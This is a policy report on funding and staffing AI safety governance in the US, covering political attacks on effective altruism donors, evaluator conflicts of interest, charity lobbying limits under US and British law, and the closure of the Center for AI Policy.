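The attacks became broader in 2026. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration was accusing effective altruism of promoting AI "doom". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it supplied many of the field's first donors and staff. Critics said the administration was trying to distract from growing public concern about AI.

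*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group the Bull Moose Project, makes the accusation in the most detail. It adds up $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged by effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic. It also puts their political giving at over $611 million, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. In September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI. A month later, Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleged a planned effort by political committees, charities and research groups to win support for a government-mandated slowdown.

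Bull Moose's totals make the network look more united than it is. Moskovitz's $135 million is only 22 percent of the political giving. The rest includes gifts from Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, whose politics have little to do with catastrophic AI risk, and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who claimed in 2022 to have given secretly to Republicans as well. Still, all of Moskovitz's political donations went to Democrats, according to the report, and a Republican official can reasonably wonder whether the organisations he funds are partisan.

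The charge of coordination is partly right too. An outsider who learns that an organisation began with active grantmaking has some reason to doubt its independence from its funder, so new organisations started this way are more exposed to the charge. But people who share a worry will say similar things even if nobody organises them.

AI companies have much more direct interests in policy. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, together with a few executives and investors, gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Concerns about private influence on AI policy apply to that money as well.

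### When the source of money disqualifies the work

An evaluator, an outside group that tests a company's models or checks its safety claims, is useful only if people trust its verdict. If the company funds the evaluator, readers will wonder whether a harsh report would have lost the evaluator its next contract. The problem is more serious when whoever is paying has more to gain from a favourable report.

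| Who pays the evaluator | What they gain from a favourable report |
|---|---|
| The company under review | A faster release and perhaps a higher share price |
| A foundation that owns the company's shares | A larger endowment |
| An employee who still holds shares | Personal wealth, even if they plan to give it away |
| A former employee who has sold all their shares | No money, though they may feel loyalty or a grudge |
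| A donor with no stake in AI | No money |

The largest new sources of money are near the top of the table. The OpenAI Foundation holds about $130 billion, and other nonprofits have questioned its independence from the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Anthropic's founders have pledged shares whose value depends on Anthropic's success. Testing a competitor's models instead doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a bad result for OpenAI could help Anthropic's shareholders.

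More money can therefore leave fewer people able to do this work credibly. Suppose a field has 50 evaluators, all paid by donors with no stake in AI. Donors with Anthropic shares then fund new organisations, which hire 20 of the 50 and train 30 newcomers. The field has grown from 50 to 80 people, but only 30 can judge Anthropic without an obvious conflict of interest. That number returns to 50 only if the independent donors can find 20 replacements.

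Companies have also begun to pay for staff inside nonprofits. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in them, or $150,000 per fellow. Most of these nonprofits probably don't judge AI companies, but one that does would be wise to decline a fellow.

Financial auditing shows that the problem can be reduced. Companies pay their own auditors, and investors still use the results, because the law limits what else auditors may sell to a client and a public body inspects their work. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid, and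 the factories they audited polluted less.

AI donors could copy much of this. Companies and shareholders could pay into a common fund, and a board with no stake in AI could choose the evaluators and set their fees. The fund would need several years' money in advance, so that a company couldn't punish a bad report by cutting off the next payment. This would make much more of the new wealth usable for evaluation, though people who distrust all AI money would still object.

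### Whether the risks change anyone's career

Nobody seems to have surveyed how often political or legal risk keeps people out of AI governance. The evidence is mostly remarks by people already in the field, which don't show how many others turned down a job. Two former officials spoke to the Associated Press about CAISSI only anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions, so people close to the centre take the risk seriously. Several researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI they would be less willing to join a reserve corps if the Department of Homeland Security ran it.

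Figures from training programmes suggest that the deterrent is weak for people early in their careers. GovAI's fellowship applications nearly doubled in 2025, the year after Cruz's letter. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (undated) that every fellow who had finished Horizon's programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon itself has more recently put the figure at over 90 percent.

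But these figures leave out people who never applied. A 45-year-old security engineer with a good salary, a clean reputation and perhaps a clearance has much more to lose than a new graduate. With 18,000 applicants, GovAI won't notice if a few hundred others stay away, but a search for someone to run a testing centre may have three serious candidates and could fail if reading about Burns deters two of them.

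Employers could easily find out more by asking every senior candidate who withdraws or turns down an offer to choose their main reasons from a short list that includes political exposure and legal risk. Even 50 answers, pooled across employers to keep them anonymous, would be better evidence than anything published so far.

### Which protections work

A legal defence fund is the simplest protection to buy. If responding to a subpoena cost $50,000 on average, a $1 million fund could pay for 20 responses. Insurers may refuse to cover a controversial nonprofit, but a donor could promise to cover its legal costs up to a limit, and would pay only if those costs arose. Federal court rules already require judges to protect non-parties to a lawsuit from significant expense when ordering them to produce documents, but a small organisation needs a lawyer to ask for that protection. By the doubling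 test, more money could remove most of this barrier within a year. Staff would still lose time, however, and a company looking for hidden backers may well ask who pays into the fund.

Protecting someone in Burns's position is harder. His history at Anthropic was public, so disclosing it again would not have helped much. Before resigning from their old job, a candidate could ask the White House to confirm in writing that it knows where they have worked and has no objection. The confirmation wouldn't be binding, but it would avoid a surprise in the first week. Donors could also offer a year's salary to specialists who lose government posts for political reasons. The donors would need legal advice, because a promise to a particular official could create a conflict of interest. A fund open to anyone who has already lost a post this way would be safer.

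Hiring people from both parties helps an organisation get a hearing, but there are few conservatives in the field to hire. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3*, the technology executive Judd Rosenblatt cites surveys in which under 2 percent of AI alignment researchers were right of centre. If that held for the 600 or so technical safety researchers in McAleese's count, at most a dozen would be right of centre. Governance staff may differ, but most organisations would probably have to recruit conservatives from outside the field and teach them about AI.

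Critics can also dismiss such hires as a disguise. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes an accusation that the movement had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". The article is about Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. If that many of his allies will sign, the message can reach people who would ignore the usual organisations. But conservatives should have real authority over the organisation's positions, because otherwise the accusation would be true and they would notice.

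Disclosure takes little effort and addresses the fairest of the criticisms. A fellowship could publish the names of each fellow's original funders, including those who gave through another organisation. The host office could keep fellows off decisions that directly affect a company in which those funders have invested. Opponents would use the information, but they usually find the connections anyway, and connections look worse when they weren't disclosed.

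An organisation with more donors can more easily show that none of them controls it. Coefficient's Alexander Berger admits that effective altruism's name "has a lot of baggage at this point". A donor from outside the movement, especially a conservative one with no AI shares, can therefore add credibility that Coefficient can't. Ten donors who all made their money at Anthropic would add little variety.

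### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Republicans will then lose the committee chairs and most of their power to subpoena nonprofits. Republican investigations of nonprofits had been expanding, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (April 2026). ICNL, which supports civil society groups, lists congressional letters sent to several nonprofits in 2026 about their links to Singham. Twenty Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October asking about fired safety researchers, and Democratic chairs could compel the company to answer.

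Members of the minority party can still write letters and publish accusations. Cruz was in the minority when he wrote about GovAI. The Justice Department remains under Trump and can investigate without Congress. The July letter from House Republicans cites a Fox News report that the department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. The elections don't affect subpoenas in private lawsuits either.

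The result could even make it harder to stay out of party politics. If Democratic committees rely heavily on AI safety groups for witnesses and draft bills, Republicans will more easily treat those groups as Democratic allies, and a group that wants to work with both parties may have to turn down some invitations. The administration that dropped Burns will still control hiring at CAISI. Unless its attitude changes, a former Anthropic researcher who wants to work there will be in much the same position until January 2029.

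## How far may a charity go to change the law?

When Democratic committee chairs start work on AI bills in January 2027, many of the people they ask for help will work for charities, and US tax law limits how much help a charity can give. Most American AI governance nonprofits are 501(c)(3) organisations, which are exempt from income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, they can do only a limited amount of lobbying and must stay out of elections.

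### What counts as lobbying

Tax law counts only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, a much narrower definition than the everyday one, which covers almost any attempt to influence a government. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4911*, legislation means bills, resolutions and similar items before Congress, a state legislature or a local council, as well as referendums. It does not include regulations or executive orders.

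The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* distinguishes two kinds of lobbying. Direct lobbying is a message to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official involved in drafting legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and take a view on it. Grassroots lobbying does the same in a message to the public, but must also encourage people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number. An article that praises a bill and recommends passing it is not grassroots lobbying if it stops there. (There is a stricter rule for some paid advertisements about well-known bills.)

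A researcher at a charity can therefore explain model testing to a senator's aide without lobbying. But telling the aide that the senator should vote for a particular testing bill is direct lobbying, even if the bill is still a specific proposal that nobody has introduced.

The most useful exception is for nonpartisan analysis. A study can reach a firm conclusion under this exception if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of a pesticide study that endorses a pending bill to ban the pesticide and names the undecided senators. The study is exempt, but would not be if the charity used it to tell readers to write to those senators. By the same reasoning, a charity could publish a balanced study that endorses an AI licensing bill and send it to every office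 in Congress.

If the charity later mails the study to 10,000 supporters with a letter asking them to contact their senators, the cost of the research, as well as the postage, may count as grassroots lobbying. Only research costs paid in the six months before the mailing can count, and the charity can avoid counting them by first distributing the study widely without the letter.

Another exception covers technical advice that a legislative committee or government body has requested in writing. The request must come from the committee as a whole, and all its members must be able to see the answer. A phone call from a senator's aide or a letter from one senator is not enough. Uninvited testimony that takes a position on a bill is direct lobbying unless it qualifies as nonpartisan analysis. A charity that expects to be asked for its opinion should therefore get the committee's request in writing.

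Comments on agency rules do not count as lobbying, so a charity could spend its entire budget telling the Commerce Department how to test models, or urging the department's AI testing centre to publish its standards. This leaves charities a lot of room to influence US policy on testing, which has recently come mostly from the president and the agencies.

Charities have less freedom on treaties. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating it with other countries, so urging senators to approve it is lobbying. A charity can still build verification equipment, publish a fair analysis of the options, and advise the State Department if an official asks in writing. The US tax agency, the IRS, has also treated foreign laws as legislation since 1973, so an American charity that asks members of the European Parliament to amend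 the AI Act is lobbying too.

### How much a charity may spend

A charity can choose a fixed limit on its lobbying spending by filing a one-page form with the IRS. Churches and private foundations can't use this option, called the 501(h) election. According to Tax Notes, Congress introduced it in 1976 out of concern about the vaguer test that had applied to every charity until then.

| Annual spending on the charity's purposes | Share it may spend on lobbying |
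|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% |
| Next $500,000 | 15% |
| Next $500,000 | 10% |
| Anything above $1.5 million | 5%, until the total allowance reaches $1 million |

A charity can spend up to a quarter of the allowance on grassroots lobbying. The spending in the first column includes administration and the lobbying itself, but not the costs of a separate fundraising department.

For a charity that spends $5 million a year, the four bands give $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $175,000, a total allowance of $400,000. Up to $100,000 of that can go on grassroots lobbying. If an advocate costs $200,000 a year with overheads, the full allowance pays for two full-time lobbyists. But an advocate who lobbies for a quarter of their time and otherwise does research or comments on agency rules uses only $50,000 of the allowance, so the charity could employ eight of them. Unpaid volunteers can lobby as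 much as they like, as The Conversation's *Nonprofits may engage in advocacy and limited lobbying but few do so* points out.

A charity reaches the $1 million cap on lobbying when its total spending reaches $17 million. The first three bands allow $225,000, and 5 percent of the remaining $15.5 million adds $775,000. A charity that spends $100 million has the same cap, so it can devote only 1 percent of its spending to lobbying. Congress has never raised the cap for inflation, although $1 million in 1976 would be worth more than $5 million today. Political Law Briefing (2026) listed the same percentages in June.

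Several small charities can spend more on lobbying than one large charity with the same total spending. Ten independent charities that each spend $1.5 million have a combined lobbying allowance of $2.25 million, while one that spends $15 million has $900,000. A donor can't get around the limit by founding ten charities with the same board, because affiliated charities share one allowance. Charities are affiliated if one has to follow another's decisions on legislation, or if people from one have enough votes on the other's board to control its decisions on legislation.

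The penalty for exceeding the limit once is mild. The charity pays a tax of 25 percent of the excess, so the $5 million charity would owe $25,000 if it spent $500,000 on lobbying. It would owe the same if it spent $300,000 but $200,000 of that went to grassroots lobbying, because the tax applies to whichever excess is larger. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period, which in practice means spending more than one and a half times its allowance for those four years.

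### Charities that keep the older test

A charity that doesn't file the form must not let lobbying become a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS decides this from all the circumstances, including the time that staff and volunteers spend, and has never set a percentage. One court found in 1955 that less than 5 percent of an organisation's time and effort was not substantial, and another found in 1974 that roughly 16 to 20 percent of spending was, so a charity between those figures can't be sure that it is within the limit.

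The penalties are also harsher. The charity can lose its tax exemption after one year of excessive lobbying, which makes all its income taxable. It then also owes 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying, and managers who knew the risk can owe another 5 percent between them.

A small AI nonprofit that lobbies should almost always file the form, but a very large charity may have good reason not to. For example, a research institution that spends $300 million a year could put $3 million into lobbying, three times the fixed cap, and still argue that 1 percent of its spending is not substantial.

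### What a private foundation can pay for

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company and mostly makes grants. It has no lobbying allowance. If it pays for lobbying, it owes a 20 percent tax on the amount, according to the IRS, and a manager who knowingly agreed can owe 5 percent, up to $10,000. If the foundation does not correct the mistake in time, it owes another 100 percent. The same taxes apply to money spent on influencing a particular election, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*.

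A foundation can still fund a charity that lobbies. The simplest way is a general support grant, which the charity can use for any of its work. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, the foundation generally owes no tax if it does not earmark the money for lobbying, even if the charity later uses it to lobby.

To avoid tax, a foundation's grant for a specific project must also stay within the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. The foundation can rely on the charity's own budget unless it has reason to doubt the figures.

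These rules fit badly with active grantmaking. If a foundation's grantmaker writes a plan to get a bill through Congress and then finds a lobbyist to carry it out, the foundation will find it hard to claim that the grant wasn't earmarked for lobbying. The grantmaker can safely use this approach to create a research group or a model-testing organisation. For lobbying, the foundation would do better to give general support to a charity that makes its own decisions about legislation.

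### Money in donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund belongs to a public charity, called the sponsor. Donors take the tax deduction when they contribute to the fund. The sponsor can give general support to charities that lobby. It can also make grants to organisations that are not charities, but only for charitable purposes and under close supervision, and many sponsors refuse to make such grants to avoid the trouble. No sponsor can pay for an election campaign.

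This matters for people with new wealth from AI companies, because a donor can't take money back once it is in the fund. An Anthropic employee who puts all their shares into such a fund will get a large tax deduction, but can then use little of that money for lobbying and none of it for elections. Anyone who might want to pay for political work should keep some shares out of the fund.

### Social welfare organisations and paired groups

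A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit. It can also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning and other work outside its social welfare purpose are not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). If it spends money on elections, it may owe tax on the amount spent or on its net investment income, whichever is smaller.

The main disadvantage of a 501(c)(4) is that donors get no tax deduction. A 2025 law slightly reduced this disadvantage. Since 2026, donors to charities can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, and the richest save at most 35 cents in federal tax per dollar deducted. Someone with an income of $10 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $950,000 and saves $332,500, so the gift costs them $667,500. They could instead give that $667,500 to a 501(c)(4). The charity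 would get about 50 percent more, but it couldn't spend most of the gift on lobbying.

Foundations can fund a 501(c)(4), but it is difficult because the IRS requires "expenditure responsibility" for grants to organisations that are not public charities. The foundation must check the organisation beforehand, sign an agreement with it on how it will use the money, and collect reports. The grant could pay for the organisation's research but not for its lobbyists.

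Many groups therefore run a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The two can share an office and staff, but they need separate accounts, and the charity can't subsidise the other's lobbying. If an employee does research for the charity three days a week and lobbies for the 501(c)(4) on the other two, the 501(c)(4) should pay 40 percent of the cost of employing them. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying partly because a charity can set up an affiliate like this. The arrangement is easy enough for an organisation with an accountant and a lawyer, but the second set of accounts and second tax return are a burden for a group of three people.

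Charities have no allowance for political campaign activity, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) confirms. They can't endorse a candidate or give money to a political action committee, though they can host a debate that treats all candidates fairly. In July 2025, the IRS told a court in Texas that the ban does not apply when a place of worship speaks to its own congregation about candidates during services, but an AI nonprofit can't use that argument.

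### Money from abroad

Foreign donors can give to American charities and 501(c)(4)s, and their money can pay for lobbying. But federal law bans foreign nationals, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, from spending money on federal, state or local elections. An AI researcher who lives in San Francisco on a work visa can therefore help pay for a lobbyist but can't give $50 to a candidate. A 501(c)(4) that accepts foreign gifts has to keep them out of any election work. The Federal Election Commission has interpreted the ban as not covering ballot measures, but Ohio in 2024 and Kansas in 2025 passed laws restricting foreign money in ballot measure campaigns.

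A group that lobbies for a foreign donor may also have to register as a foreign agent, as Senator Cruz suggested GovAI should have done. A foreign gift alone does not normally create that duty, but a donor's request to oppose a particular bill might, so general support is safer here too. A group that registers under the ordinary lobbying disclosure law is usually exempt, unless the work is mainly for a foreign government or political party. In February 2025, the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign-agent law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. That lowered the risk of prosecution for now, but the Justice Department can still sue, and another attorney general could reverse the policy.

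### How Britain draws the line

In England and Wales, charities have no fixed limit on what they can spend trying to change the law. Under the Charity Commission's guidance, a charity can campaign for a new law if this supports its charitable purpose, but campaigning can't remain its only activity indefinitely. The charity can't support a political party or candidate. Its trustees, who are legally responsible for it, have to be able to justify the campaign as a good use of its money.

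A British charity with a budget of £5 million could spend £1 million, a fifth of its budget, on a year's campaign for an AI safety law. An American charity of similar size that had made the 501(h) election could spend only 8 percent of its budget on lobbying without paying tax. But the British rule depends more on the trustees' judgement, and cautious trustees may spend much less than it allows.

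Britain strictly limits the purposes a charity may have. In 1982, a court refused charitable status to a trust that Amnesty International had set up, because some of its purposes were political, such as changing the laws of other countries. A group that exists only to get Parliament to ban superintelligence would probably face the same objection. It could operate as an ordinary nonprofit company, without a charity's tax benefits. The United States has a similar rule for groups that campaign for a goal only legislation can achieve.

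### How little charities lobby

Few American charities come close to their lobbying limits. *The Retreat of Influence* (Faulk, Kim and MacIndoe, 2023) found 10,233 charities that reported lobbying in tax filings from 2016 to 2019, roughly 3 percent of those that file a full return. About half of them had made the 501(h) election, and the median charity among these spent $10,394 a year on lobbying, about the most that a charity with a $52,000 budget may spend under the election.

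Faulk and colleagues also surveyed about 2,300 charities in 2022. Only 25 percent said they had ever lobbied, compared with 74 percent in a survey from 2000. They acknowledge that the earlier survey deliberately included many more charities that lobbied, so the difference may not reflect a real collapse in lobbying. Of the earlier survey's 1,738 respondents, 1,155 came from a pool of about 5,000 charities that had reported lobbying or made the 501(h) election.

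A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the 74 percent is a simple average. If nine in ten of those 1,155 charities said they had lobbied, then about 42 percent of the other charities had too. If all 1,155 had, the figure for the others falls to 22 percent, slightly below the 2022 result. The decline may therefore be much smaller than it looks, or may not have happened.

The evidence that charities misunderstand the law is stronger. In 2022, only 32 percent knew that they could support or oppose federal legislation, and only 18 percent knew that they could lobby if part of their budget came from the federal government. They knew the prohibitions much better, with 91 percent aware that they could not endorse a candidate. Larger charities are better informed, but only half of those with budgets of at least $10 million knew that they could lobby, according to *Nonprofit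 lobbying* (Sato 2026).

It is less clear that ignorance of the rules keeps charities out of policy work. Of the charities that did not engage in policy, 56 percent said it was irrelevant to their mission, and a local theatre that doesn't want to lobby has little reason to learn the rules. Fear of looking partisan also plays a part. Researchers interviewed 40 of the survey's respondents and found this fear in many of them, according to George Mason University's *New Report Reveals More Measured Approach to Political Advocacy Among Nonprofits* (2024). The pressure has probably grown since then. *State of Nonprofits 2026* (Grundhoefer, Smith Arrillaga and Buteau, 2026) surveyed 380 nonprofits in February, and 48 percent reported pressure to change how they publicly describe their work.

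These surveys cover food banks and arts groups as well as think tanks, and there does not seem to be one of AI governance organisations. Those organisations are more likely to know the rules, since policy is their main business, but their funders' terms may restrict them more than the law does. Some foundations ban lobbying in their standard grant agreements, although the law requires only that they do not earmark a grant to a public charity for lobbying. They could remove the ban at no cost. If all of a $5 million charity's income came with that ban, the charity could legally spend $400,000 on lobbying but would have no money it was allowed to use.

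### Which posts a charity can fund

For any particular post, the legal limits depend on what the person does and on where the salary comes from.

| Post | Paid by a public charity | Paid by a foundation grant earmarked for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign worker for a candidate | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lobbyist for a particular bill or treaty | Capped | Taxed as lobbying |
| Organiser who asks the public to call Congress about a bill | Capped, at a quarter of the allowance | Taxed as lobbying |
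| Author of a balanced study that endorses a bill | Free | Free |
| Specialist who comments on agency rules for testing models | Free | Free |
| Engineer who builds equipment to verify an agreement | Free | Free |

Most of the unstaffed problems described so far need people in the last three rows. Tax law helps explain why a large, well-funded think tank may employ hundreds of researchers and only a few lobbyists, but not why so few engineers work on verification or why nobody has produced a credible scorecard of AI companies.

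A 501(c)(4) can hire as many lobbyists as it can pay for, so by the doubling test, a bigger budget would help fill a lobbying post within a year if the donor were willing to give up the tax deduction. Doubling a charity's budget would help much less. If the $5 million charity grew to $10 million, its lobbying allowance would rise from $400,000 to $650,000, enough for one more full-time lobbyist at $200,000, but a charity that grew from $20 million to $40 million could not add any.

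## Why do donors leave lawful advocacy unfunded?

The law lets donors pay for much more advocacy than they do. Suppose the $400 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 had gone as general support to 80 American charities of equal size. If all of them had made the 501(h) election, they could have spent $32 million on lobbying without owing tax. Social welfare organisations could have spent any amount. But Tristan Williams, who had worked for a Washington advocacy group, estimated that year that all donors paid for only about $20 million of direct advocacy on AI safety. His estimate is very rough, but it suggests that donors' choices limit advocacy spending more than the law does.

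### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Williams's former employer, the Center for AI Policy, started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It was a social welfare organisation that wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced models and to create a small office that could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. The group drafted a complete bill and hired lobbyists with long experience of Congress to explain it. It held 406 meetings with congressional staff, but ran out of money and closed in mid-2025.

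The meetings show that staff were willing to listen, but a change to a bill would be stronger evidence of influence. Three congressional offices did accept the group's edits to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. The group was also the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Endorsing a bill takes almost no work, so it is surprising that no one else had done so. Williams concludes that nobody really knows how much the group achieved.

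The group had once raised money easily. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, recalls that in 2024 several donors gave at least $100,000 each after a half-hour call. It took about 80 hours to find a new employee and about one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. In 2025, the group's income fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, and by May it had $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund had all turned it down. The $1.6 million would have been 0.4 percent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety that year.

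### Competing explanations

Green-Lowe and Williams have both written about why the group's funding stopped. Both worked there and want donors to fund more advocacy, so what they admit about the group's mistakes deserves more weight than their criticism of funders.

Williams admits that the group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding team members left early. Several people who knew the funders told Williams that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and Williams came to give the failings more weight. But Williams also thinks funders hold advocacy to a much higher standard than research.

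Green-Lowe puts more of the blame on the funders' backgrounds. From LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and 5 political advocates among the people who evaluate AI safety grants at five large funders. Only one person had definitely spent years in advocacy. The other four come from counting five people as half an advocate each and ten people with internships or similar experience as 15 percent of an advocate each.

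Green-Lowe chose these weights and counted recent graduates as researchers, but no plausible weights would make the advocates a majority. The count can't show whether grantmakers' backgrounds affect their decisions. Funders could test that by asking a few experienced lobbyists to score old applications without knowing which ones had succeeded.

Most of the funders' known comments on the case come from messages that Green-Lowe published. Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It also said it applied an "especially high bar" to social welfare organisations, because grants to them are sensitive and few donors will make them. Longview said its donors could not fund all the promising policy projects it had. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the group earlier, admitted relying mainly on the opinions of people in Washington.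 A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the group would blur its warnings about extinction to gain political influence.

This evidence fits Williams's account better than Green-Lowe's. Doubts about a lobbying group's political skill are an ordinary reason to refuse it money. But Open Philanthropy also confirmed that the group had to meet a higher standard because of the kind of organisation it was. The group might have met that standard if it had been better run, but a research group with the same faults might have survived.

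Green-Lowe had earlier helped counties score applications for homelessness grants, and wanted AI safety funders to publish similar written criteria with points for each. One grantmaker objected that lobbyists would then hold hundreds of useless meetings to raise their scores. That is a real risk, but funders could score the quality of meetings too. With even a rough list of priorities, Green-Lowe would have known what to aim for before hiring ten people.

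### What share of the money goes to advocacy

Williams estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy. Published grants suggested a share of less than 2 percent, though Williams hadn't added them all up. Someone familiar with the funders gave a best guess of 2.5 percent, which Williams applied to a guess of $800 million for total AI safety spending to get $20 million for advocacy. Allowing for unpublished grants, Williams was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Total spending could have been anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Combining the extremes gives between $4 million and $300 million for advocacy, so the $20 million figure is little more than an informed guess.

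Green-Lowe counted people instead of money and found 202.5 full-time equivalents in research on US AI governance and 55.75 in advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe usually rounds this to three, while Williams thinks five is more realistic. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, repeats the 2025 estimate of 3.6 and does not make a new count. The ratio depends heavily on who counts as an advocate. It would fall to two if 30 of the researchers spent enough time briefing officials to count as advocates.

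A third figure comes from a 2026 appeal to donors, which says that only three of 158 grants Coefficient made in 2025 were for policy work. That count came from searching a public list for the word "policy". A reader soon named several more grants of over $1 million, including ones to GovAI and CNAS. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to who funds the field, counts 226 public grants for the same year, using the lists of two Coefficient funds. Three is therefore too low a count of grants for policy work, though it may be too high a count of grants for advocacy, because none of the three recipients could do much lobbying.

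Public lists also understate funding for advocacy because they leave out a lot of political giving. The *Bulletin* gives no total for Coefficient's unpublished AI grants, and Longview doesn't appear to publish most of the grants it recommends. Some funders have said they might not disclose grants for political advocacy. A charity may spend part of a general support grant on lobbying, and individuals give directly to candidates.

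Donors have funded some lawful advocacy. According to 80,000 Hours, the campaign that stopped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws relied on philanthropic support. In August 2024, Coefficient recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a social welfare organisation that lobbies Congress.

Research very probably gets several times as much money as advocacy. Whether that is a mistake depends on what each problem still lacks. Green-Lowe lists eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or presented to legislators. More papers on those policies would probably achieve little. But verifying an agreement about AI chips still requires equipment that engineers have not yet invented. The CeSIA essay recommends at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three, but includes no calculation to support either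 number.

### The case for caution

A bad advocacy campaign can set back its own cause, while a bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. If Republican legislators first hear about catastrophic risk from a group they consider Democratic, they may dismiss the whole subject, including proposals they might otherwise have liked. Even a well-run group with conservative staff would then have trouble getting them to listen.

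Bad laws can also last for decades. Williams acknowledges that Congress rarely repeals a law completely, on average less than once per two-year term. A licensing law written around today's training methods could still be in force after developers have switched to other methods. According to the CeSIA essay, policy analyst Dean Ball takes superintelligence seriously but fears this kind of lock-in and prefers light regulation. The disagreement is mostly about probabilities. Someone who thinks AI is as likely as not to escape human control will accept a clumsy law, while someone who puts the chance at 1 percent has good reason to wait for a better one.

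Advocates can also waste the little time officials have for AI. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it. Staff who specialise in technology have more, but for the rest, one poor half-hour meeting could use up all of that time. They might then refuse the next group that asks for a meeting, however good its proposal.

Warnings about AI can even encourage people to build it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that warnings without concrete proposals can contribute to a race, and worry about AI was part of the reason people founded companies such as OpenAI.

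There is also a good argument for quiet work. *lukeprog's quick takes* calls the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, but credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who worked for years mostly behind the scenes. Its examples include export controls on chips, the network of AI safety institutes and the draft European code of practice for AI developers. This is a better argument against splashy campaigns than against lobbying, since most of the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings were also behind the scenes.

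Large funders have an extra reason for caution, because a scandal at one grantee can damage the others. As an invented example, suppose a funder pays for $100 million of policy research and training and is considering a $2 million advocacy grant. If there is a 2 percent chance of a scandal that makes half of the other work useless, the expected loss is $1 million. The advocacy would have to do $3 million worth of good to match a safe $2 million grant. For a donor whose other policy grants total only $2 million, the expected loss from the same risk would be $20,000. A large funder can therefore sensibly demand much more from advocacy than a small one does. The small donor's lower bar isn't necessarily better, though, because a scandal can also harm groups that other people fund.

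### Why waiting may not keep AI out of politics

The usual reply is that AI is becoming political whatever safety donors do. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $260,000 in 2023. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. If safety groups stay away, officials will hear mostly from companies.

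The essay also reports that 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Advocates therefore still had people to talk to in both parties.

This is a strong argument for funding some advocacy, but a weaker one for funding any particular group, because a careless group could still hasten or deepen a partisan split. Some of the other dangers are easier to reduce. Congress can give a law an expiry date so that a bad rule is less likely to last. Good meetings may make policymakers more willing to make time for later ones. Representative Bill Foster visited a Center for AI Policy event at which students demonstrated dangerous uses of AI, and later attended other AI safety events.

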